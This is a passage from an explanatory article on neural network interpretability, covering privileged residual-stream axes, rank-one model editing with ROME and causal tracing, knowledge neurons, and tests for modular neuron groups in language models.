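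The third target, a set of linguistic features, is the closest to matching units with trees. The researchers used invented words with correct or incorrect inflections for word endings, and grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of 12 types for syntax. For categories, they used pairs such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and the same sentence with "gems". The last two sets were people's ratings of 13,372 words, one for how strongly each word relates to senses such as sight and smell, and the other for emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

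| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models in which native was higher | Score with the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Syntax | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

The networks' own units did better on average than random directions for every type of feature and for each of the 12 types of sentence. The advantage tended to be larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for purely structural rules. The units also did better on average in all 32 combinations of target and depth, covering four depths in the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 28 of them.

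A coordinate can match a feature better than a random direction does and still be polysemantic. For example, a coordinate might equal 0.8 times one feature plus 0.6 times another, where the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It would correlate 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second, so it wouldn't have a single meaning, but it would usually match either feature far better than a random mixture of hundreds of coordinates would. The rotation test therefore can't show that each coordinate stands for one thing.

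### How far the native coordinates are from the best rotation

For the last column of the table, de Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to find the rotation whose single axes matched the targets as closely as possible, then measured the score on separate data. The best rotation beat the native coordinates for every target in all 12 models. For other models and linguistic features the gap was large, which is why they call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best possible.

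In both brain experiments, with all the voxels in the language regions included, the native axes score only about 35% of the way from random to best. The random, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The researchers say the gap is smaller for brain data than for the other targets, so the native axes are probably relatively further from the best rotation there.

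The best rotation is fitted using labelled examples, so its higher scores aren't surprising. The researchers were more concerned that it might score higher by using different axes for each task. To check this, they fitted one rotation to all 16 feature tasks at once, and it scored almost the same as rotations fitted separately.

This rules out that problem, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The 16 tasks contain only 23 quantities to match, counting each type of rating separately, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates. One rotation can therefore give each quantity its own axis. A rotation might not be able to do the same for every feature in the model, especially if there are more features than coordinates, as the superposition hypothesis suggests.

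The native coordinates also made the features easier to predict from a few units. The researchers trained a linear predictor for each feature on all the coordinates, using a method that discourages large weights, and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed. Their measure was kurtosis, which for weights w with mean w̄ is

kurtosis = mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / (mean of (w − w̄)²)² − 3

The kurtosis of 100 weights is −2 if half are 1 and half are −1, and about 95 if one is 1 and the rest are 0. In every model, the kurtosis was higher for the native coordinates than for random rotations, so the weights were concentrated in fewer coordinates.

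A search for single matching units could miss this form of localisation, because a feature may depend on a small group of units. But the predictors are the researchers' own, and the model's later layers may use the information differently. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that concentrating a feature in a few units could reduce interference between features.

### Why the residual stream has special coordinates at all

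In theory, the residual stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. Unlike MLP neurons, they don't pass through a nonlinearity one at a time, so we could rotate the stream, adjust every layer's weights to match, and get the same outputs.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why trained models don't follow this theory. They considered layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a block uses it, and the rounding of numbers in computer arithmetic, which happens coordinate by coordinate. They confidently ruled out both and tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, the method that adjusts the weights during training.

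The simplest training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by the recent size of that weight's gradients:

change in a weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. Gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4. On Adam's first step, with the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, m/√v is 1 for both weights, so they move by equal amounts. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first axis, its components become 5 and 0, and Adam moves only along that axis. In the original axes, this is a move in the ratio 3 to 4 instead of 1 to 1. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on which axes we use, unlike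 that of gradient descent.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) examines this in a much simpler model, in which the weights form a product UVᵀ. Rotating both matrices by the same Q leaves the product unchanged, because UQ(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Gradient descent and the newer methods Muon and Shampoo preserve this symmetry, while Adam and other methods that rescale each weight separately break it. If Adam is the main cause in language models too, training one with a method that preserves the symmetry should remove most of the effect.

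Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, followed up Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis. They started from the observation that residual coordinates vary widely in scale, although theory predicts roughly equal scales. In a comment on the work, Caples wrote that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small batches of data, favours no direction, so a model trained with it would be very unlikely to line up its features with the coordinates by chance. Adam does treat the coordinates as special, but Caples wrote only that this "somehow" makes features align with them. He also guessed that the alignment would persist if training switched from Adam to gradient descent partway through, because nothing in gradient descent would remove it.

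A method that depends on the axes can make some coordinates larger or more variable than others, but this alone doesn't explain why a coordinate would match word endings, or match a coordinate in another model. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the MLP neurons could explain this. Adam also adjusts the weights that connect each neuron to the residual stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may take on their pattern of responses, and if different models develop similar neurons, their residual coordinates would then be similar too.

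Theory also gives a reason to expect networks to have similar neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task. A hard task has fewer possible solutions than an easy one, so networks trained on it tend to converge. The result extends to single units when a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This covers MLP neurons but not the residual stream, so the stream's privileged coordinates must arise through the neurons or have some other cause. The researchers have not yet tested whether the most privileged coordinates get their input from a few neurons.

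Results from partly trained models support the view that the effect is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters at 29 points during training. The two models in each pair differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training data. Before training, the native coordinates had an average advantage of 0.003 over random rotations, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the average advantage had risen to 0.014, with increases at all five sizes.

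Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens, and it continued up to the last checkpoint. In the four larger sizes, the overall scores peaked early, fell and only partly recovered, while the native advantage grew slowly. So the privileged axes don't simply reflect the models becoming more similar.

### Are language models really different from vision networks?

de Varda and colleagues report one substantial difference between their results and those of Khosla and colleagues. In vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the native units were much closer to the best rotation than they were in language models. If that comparison is fair, single units are a much better guide to what a vision network represents.

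The researchers suggest that language may require coordinates to be reused more. The same vector has to carry information about word endings, syntax, meaning and the wider discourse, and there might not be enough coordinates to give each its own. They see a possible parallel in the human brain, whose language regions seem to process word meaning and syntax together. They leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from current language models.

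But the difference could also come from the choice of layer. Channels in convolutional networks generally pass through a nonlinearity one at a time, and *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) explores the hypothesis that such nonlinearities cause networks to favour certain axes. Residual coordinates have no such nonlinearity. A fairer comparison would rotate the MLP neurons, which might be much closer to the best rotation. The small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found are a reason to expect this, but that work ablated neurons and did not compare them with rotated ones.

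Averaging over tokens also makes the test less sensitive to features tied to one word, so it may miss some localised features. A coordinate that is 10 at one token of a 20-token sentence and 0 at the others has an average of only 0.5. The averaging affects native and rotated coordinates alike. In the vision test, Bau and colleagues kept the position of every activation, so a unit that responded to a small object could still be matched to it.

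The 80% drop in AlexNet is not directly comparable to the drop of about 8% between language models, because the first is in the number of concepts above a threshold and the second is in an average correlation. The comparison with the best rotation is more informative because it uses the same kind of score for both types of network.

The language models were also small. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 900 times as many. The native advantage was still growing when Pythia's training ended, so longer training might strengthen it. But the study of training included no model above 410 million parameters.

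Evidence is also missing for image generators. AlexNet is a classifier, and Khosla and colleagues' summary of their work mentions no generators. A rotation test on the church generator would show how much better its tree channels are than random mixtures of the same 512 channels. Each channel also passes through a nonlinearity separately, so a large drop like AlexNet's seems likely.

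## Can a fact be located in a language model's weights?

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model needs information that isn't in the prompt and must come from its weights. That information could be in one neuron, in one layer, or spread over the whole network. The best-known method for locating it developed from a way of changing GANs, and David Bau worked on both.

### A layer as a memory

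In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to change the rules behind a generator's pictures, such as what goes on top of a tower, instead of editing the pictures one by one. They treated the weights of one layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored value for a matching key.

A key, k, is the list of activations that enter the layer at one position of the grid. A value, v, is the patch of activations that the layer produces from it. In a layer with 512 channels in and 256 out, a key has 512 numbers. The 3 × 3 filters spread its effect over nine positions, so a value has 256 × 9, or 2,304. The layer's weights form a matrix W that converts keys into values:

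v ≈ Wk

The method relies on similar places having similar keys. If the tops of towers in different pictures have nearly the same key, changing the value for that key changes all of them.

Storing pairs without errors would be easy if every key had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others. But at most 512 keys can be at right angles in a space of 512 dimensions. Real keys overlap, so W is a compromise that keeps the total squared error small. To add a new pair, k\* and v\*, the researchers looked for the matrix that returns exactly v\* for k\* and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible. The solution is

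new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value we want and the value the layer gives now. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the layer normally receives, so C measures how much those keys use each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from the directions they use most. The update is the product of a single column, Λ, and a single row, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so it has rank one.

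A small invented example shows what C does. Suppose keys have two coordinates, which are uncorrelated, and the squares of the first add up to four times as much as those of the second. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 1.25. The key (1, 1) gets the full correction, as it should. The key (1, 0), which lies along the coordinate with the larger sum of squares, gets 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and (0, 1) gets 80%. Without C, both would get 50%.

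This formula is exact only for a linear layer. A generator's layers include nonlinear steps, so the researchers kept the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ and used gradient descent to find the column Λ.

### Trees on top of towers

In their program, a user copies something from one picture, such as a treetop, and pastes it over the top of a tower in another. The user then marks similar places in a few more pictures to set the key. Applying the change to a StyleGAN2 takes about eight seconds, and the generator then draws trees growing out of towers in new pictures.

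The researchers tested their edit on 10,000 generated pictures of churches, replacing domes with either spires or trees. The edit turned 92% of dome pixels into spires in one case and 49% into trees in the other. Adjusting all of the generator's weights to fit the same examples converted only 41% and 10%, and it changed the rest of the picture much more.

They also compared the method with the *GAN Dissection* approach of switching off units. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes draws text like the watermarks on stock photographs. They found the units that best matched this text and counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

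| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to damage the main content of the pictures, while the rank-one edit left it almost unchanged. The edit partly relied on the units, because its target was a picture from which switching off 30 of them had removed the text. Even so, one direction across the layer's channels controlled watermarks more cleanly than either set of channels did.

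Another experiment changed a relationship between two objects, which is closer to a fact than a single object such as a tree is. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to a shiny table. Using 15 pairs of scenes, Bau and colleagues found a rank-one change that reversed this effect, so that adding windows reduced the reflections.

### Causal tracing

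Meng and colleagues applied the same model of memory to language models. To find which layer to edit and at which token, they first developed causal tracing, which runs the language model three times on a prompt.

The first run is normal, and the researchers save the activations. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses most of the information about which landmark the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers continue from there. The score for that activation is

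indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A high score means that the restored activation carries enough information to bring back some of the right answer.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

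The researchers then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. These numbers don't identify a single layer, because the method restores several neighbouring MLP layers at once, sometimes ten.

To check that the MLP blocks were responsible for the effect, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This difference did not appear when they fixed the attention outputs instead. So information in the early layers seems to affect the answer only through the middle MLP blocks.

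From this, the researchers proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject when they process the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix of one MLP block. The key is the pattern of activations across all the block's neurons at the last subject token, averaged over texts in which random words precede "Space Needle". The value is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A second term in the loss penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a landmark. The formula from the GAN work then inserts this key and value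 into the matrix, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

To test the method, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. They also checked paraphrases of the prompt, and similar subjects for which the old answer is still right. The table gives the success rates in per cent for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

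| Model | Method | Inserted statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the layer's weights by ordinary training, inserted the statement just as well but also changed the answers for many other subjects, while ROME hardly affected those answers. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote about him working with the physician Joseph Lister, but it described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics, much as it had before.

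ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as effective for up to 10,000 facts.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits in the middle layers, around layer 18, carried over best to paraphrases. Since causal tracing had pointed to the same region, they took this as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store the facts.

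### Does tracing show where to edit?

Both of those results are averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested the connection fact by fact. If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a particular fact, editing that layer should work especially well for that fact.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one. Many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, including some in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible improvement the edit achieved:

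rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Both probabilities are for the false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with a stronger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

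ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others.

But the finding doesn't depend on ROME's high scores. The researchers also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and gave all four methods other tasks, such as erasing a true fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left 41.5% unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on a task modelled on the tracing set-up, in which the edit has to restore the right answer when noise is added to the subject's name. Tests with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and other measures of success gave similar results.

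An edit can work even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that it does so by overriding what the other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five layers adds 2 points in favour of "Seattle". An edit that makes a sixth layer add 15 points for "Paris" will change the answer, even though the sixth layer never contained anything about Seattle and the other five still do.

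This fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store a fact, but not the idea that a successful edit shows which layer stored it. The averages can still match, since the middle layers may be both where facts are most often stored and where they are easiest to edit.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. They think tracing finds where activations carry the information, whereas editing finds where a change would be effective. They also caution that their results may not hold for models larger than GPT-J.

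### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) made the stronger claim that a fact depends on a few individual neurons. The paper studied BERT-base, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text and has about 110 million parameters and 36,864 MLP neurons.

For each neuron, let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when the researchers set the neuron's activation to a, and let ā be its normal activation. Its score is

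attribution = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

The integral adds up the effects of raising the activation gradually from zero to normal. When only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the drop in probability from ablating that neuron. The researchers approximated it with gradients at 20 steps.

A neuron might score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than its fact, so the researchers used several wordings of the prompt for each fact and kept the neurons that scored well on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is partly a choice, like the 20 units in the GAN studies, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average for each type of fact was between two and five.

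Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts of different types shared 0.09. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

A 29% drop often won't change the answer, though. If the right word had a probability of 0.60, the drop would lower it to about 0.43, which may still be the highest. When the researchers rewrote the output weights of these neurons to replace one answer with another, the new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they used random neurons.

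The closest parallel to removing trees was an attempt to erase a whole type of fact. The researchers chose the 20 neurons that appeared most often for facts about birthplaces and set their output weights to zero. Perplexity on birthplaces roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, but rose by only 1.1% on other types of fact. The effect is quite selective, but a starting perplexity of 1,450 means the model was already poor at predicting birthplaces. Erasing work locations was less selective, raising perplexity by 141% on those facts and by 10% on the others.

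The method did badly when Meng and colleagues tried it on a larger model, GPT-2 XL. The model gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which the method's success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86% on GPT-J and T5-XL, which has about 3 billion parameters.

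Findings about depth also differ. Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, not the middle ones. This may be partly because they measured neurons at the blank, where the model produces its answer, while the middle-layer effect in GPT-2 XL is at the subject's name. Causal tracing also showed strong effects in the last layers at the point where the answer appears.

### Grammar in two neurons

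Niu and colleagues tested whether the method for finding knowledge neurons identifies anything specific to knowledge. They applied it to grammar in BERT, using phrases such as "this student" and "these students", and found one neuron for singular and another for plural. The method identified the plural neuron for every word pair they tried with "these" or "those", and never for pairs with "this" or "that".

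Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that had not been used to find it. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. The researchers conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together, rather than a rule of grammar.

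Ablating the neuron also rarely changed which word the model preferred. In the test where ablation did the most harm, the model still preferred the grammatical word in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues needing roughly 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, though that is a different task in a much larger model.

These results are evidence for localisation as well as against it. The plural neuron matches a feature and measurably affects it. Niu and colleagues object to calling its contents "knowledge", and they make the same objection to ROME.

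### Ottawa is still the capital of Canada

An edit that changes a fact should change every output that depends on that fact. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued the reversed sentence as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". In another edit, they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache. The model then recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

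They repeated these tests on larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. At least 96% of the edits worked on the original prompt, but far fewer worked on reversed sentences or synonyms. Other researchers, whom they cite, tested whether an edit also changed the consequences of a fact. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the city where they studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods passed about 50% of these tests, compared with about 90% of tests using simple paraphrases.

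Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this, writing that GPT stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the reverse association, so changing both takes two edits. On that view, the model does store facts, and the Ottawa result shows how it stores them. A memory with the subject as its key wouldn't be expected to work backwards. The synonym failure is harder to explain this way, unless "toothache" and "tooth pain" have very different keys.

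Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" and that researchers need to study the whole circuit, including attention. They also found that the separation between an early MLP stage and a late attention stage is missing when they trace grammar and when they trace many facts.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) likewise treats the assumption that facts have fixed locations as a simplification, and proposes "query localization" instead. Even when a search finds a correct set of neurons, there may be other correct sets. Cavus and colleagues examined hallucination neurons in 2026 and found that most had close substitutes that the search had missed.

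### What does a successful edit show?

An edit like ROME resembles insertion in the GAN experiments more than ablation. It shows that one matrix can supply a new answer that later layers use, but not that the old answer came from that matrix.

Whether erasing a fact counts as the missing ablation depends on how researchers erase it. Hase and colleagues searched for any change that made the right answer less likely. Such a change could suppress the answer with a new signal and leave the original information intact. Dai and colleagues set existing weights to zero, which can't add a new signal in this way. Their method gives better evidence that the model used the affected neurons, but the modest effects suggest that much of the information was elsewhere.

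ROME could change where the model places the Space Needle without moving many other landmarks only because the Space Needle's key is sufficiently different from theirs. The key is a pattern across the whole layer of neurons, so a fact can be located precisely without having a neuron of its own. The watermark edit in StyleGAN2 worked the same way.

Later editing methods still rely on assumptions about where facts are stored. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET among these methods, and checks the assumption in a toy model trained on synthetic facts. Causal tracing gave higher scores to the first of the toy model's two MLP layers. But a two-layer model can't show how a fact might be spread over dozens of layers. The largest model in these editing experiments is Llama 2 7B, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters.

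## Do units for related abilities form groups?

The location of the Space Needle is a single fact, whereas an ability such as arithmetic covers many tasks, from adding two numbers to solving an equation. A language model could use much the same units for all of these tasks, and other units for grammar or for judging people's feelings. Researchers call a set of units a module if the tasks within an ability share them and tasks outside it mostly don't use them.

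### How to test for a group

To look for an arithmetic module, researchers find the units that matter most for one task, such as addition, then ablate them and test the model on other tasks. If the units belong to an arithmetic module, ablating them should impair multiplication but not grammar.

A test of whether units form a group for arithmetic should include other arithmetic tasks besides addition, because the units might serve only addition. It should also include tasks unrelated to arithmetic, because the units might be necessary for everything the model does, like the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found.

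The test also needs baselines, because removing any units may do some harm. The simplest baseline is to remove the same number of random units. A stricter one is to remove units that are as active as the chosen ones, since very active units may have a large effect on later layers whatever they represent. Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison for their knowledge neurons.

### Four domains in six models

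Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, using 46 tasks from four domains chosen to match four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks concern language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty concern formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine concern physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine concern social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers acknowledge that for many of these tasks nobody has checked which brain network people use.

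Each task consists of pairs of problems with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For every MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for one problem and 1 for the other. If the gradient is 0.5, the neuron's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the gradient is zero, the score is zero too, because the neuron responds differently to the two problems but has no influence on the answer. The researchers took these measurements at the last token before the answer, so they would miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt.

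They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then compared tasks using intersection over union, the measure Bau and colleagues used for GAN masks, but applied it to sets of neurons instead of areas of a picture. The average overlap between tasks in the same domain was 12.9%, which means that two such tasks share roughly 23% of their neurons. The overlap between tasks in different domains was 3.0%, which means that they share about 6%.

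Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so tasks from different domains still share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The domains are separate only in the sense that tasks within a domain share even more neurons.

In the ablation test, the researchers changed the neurons for one task while the model did another. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the altered version of the second task. The table shows the average overlap (in per cent) and the average loss of accuracy (in percentage points) for each domain.

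| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points for pairs in different domains. Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, and if each domain counted equally, the same-domain fall would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the fall on social tasks and the fall on other tasks was not statistically significant, so the causal evidence for a social module is weak.

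The baseline is neurons from other domains rather than random neurons. This is reasonable because there are the same number of them and they also matter for some task, but it doesn't control for how active the neurons are.

### How much do the models depend on these neurons?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the ablation method. Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5 32B, ablating with average values and with zeros. The pattern was the same, but using averages instead of the original method reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 points to 1.8.

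The original method gives the neurons values that belong to the wrong answer, so it pushes the model towards that answer, much as an insertion pushes a GAN towards drawing a door. Using the average value instead only removes the information. The small losses with averages suggest that these neurons can sway the answer, but the model can usually find the right one without them.

The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of this drop is mathematical, because larger sets are more likely to overlap. But the ablations showed the same trend in Qwen2.5 32B, where disabling the neurons ranked in the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The specialised neurons are therefore the few at the top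 of the ranking, and many of the others serve several domains.

One example looks more like removing trees from a generated image of a church. The researchers asked the same model how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. When they set the top language neurons to zero, the model gave a physically correct answer with grammatical errors. When they set the top physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The demonstration used the top 5% of neurons, or about 88,000, and covered only this one question.

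### Is the grouping stronger in larger models?

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within / across domains (%) | Accuracy lost within / across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 | 11.1 / 3.2 | 23.5 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.4 / 2.6 | 24.0 / 2.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 13.9 / 2.3 | 26.4 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 11.7 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 14.2 / 3.5 | 25.8 / 2.3 |
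| Mistral Large | 123 | 12.5 / 2.9 | 23.1 / 2.7 |

There is no clear trend with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them rose from 3.5 to 4.3 between the two Mistral models, but fell from 4.8 to 4.1 between the two Qwen models. With only six models from four families, a small trend could easily go unnoticed, but the pattern does appear in more than one model.

Han and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the same answer for both versions of a problem. Its neurons showed some grouping, but most of this disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. The datasets alone therefore don't produce four groups. This doesn't show that groups become sharper with size, because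 the main difference between GPT-2 and the other models is that it can't do the reasoning tasks.

### Agreement, but not grammar in general

A module for "language" might contain smaller groups, or it might be a module for something narrower. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for groups within grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 types of grammatical contrast. Each type had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

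Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, for which de Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage over random directions. For each type of contrast, they compared the absolute value of each unit's activation at the last token between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They kept the 1% of units with the largest difference relative to its statistical uncertainty.

When they did this separately on two halves of the sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same, depending on the contrast. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap then fell to about 1%, as expected by chance, so the method doesn't simply pick the same unusually active units every time.

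Different types of agreement also shared units. In English, verbs agree with subjects ("the keys are"), nouns agree with determiners ("those boys"), and words like "herself" agree with the person they refer to. On average, these types shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, compared with 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. A 23% share corresponds to an intersection over union of about 13%, close to the within-domain average in the larger models.

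Most other categories of grammar did not form groups like this. The sentence types that linguists classify under quantifiers, for example, shared very few units, although each type had its own consistent set. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 types. So these models seem to have units that are shared across types of agreement, but no general grammar module.

In the study by Han and colleagues, five of the eight tasks in the language domain are about agreement. The domain's neurons may form a group mainly because the neurons for agreement do, and a broader choice of language tasks might have given a less compact group.

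Some of the shared agreement units may respond to odd sentences more generally. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking any grammatical rule. The units that responded to these changes had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. This overlap is slightly below the lowest overlap between two agreement categories, and above the overlap between agreement and other grammar.

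The groups partly carried over between languages. In Gemma 3 4B, agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10% on average, while those for English and Chinese overlapped by 2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

The ablation results show why a comparison with random units is necessary. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on sentences that the researchers hadn't used to choose the units.

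| Ablation | Chosen units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
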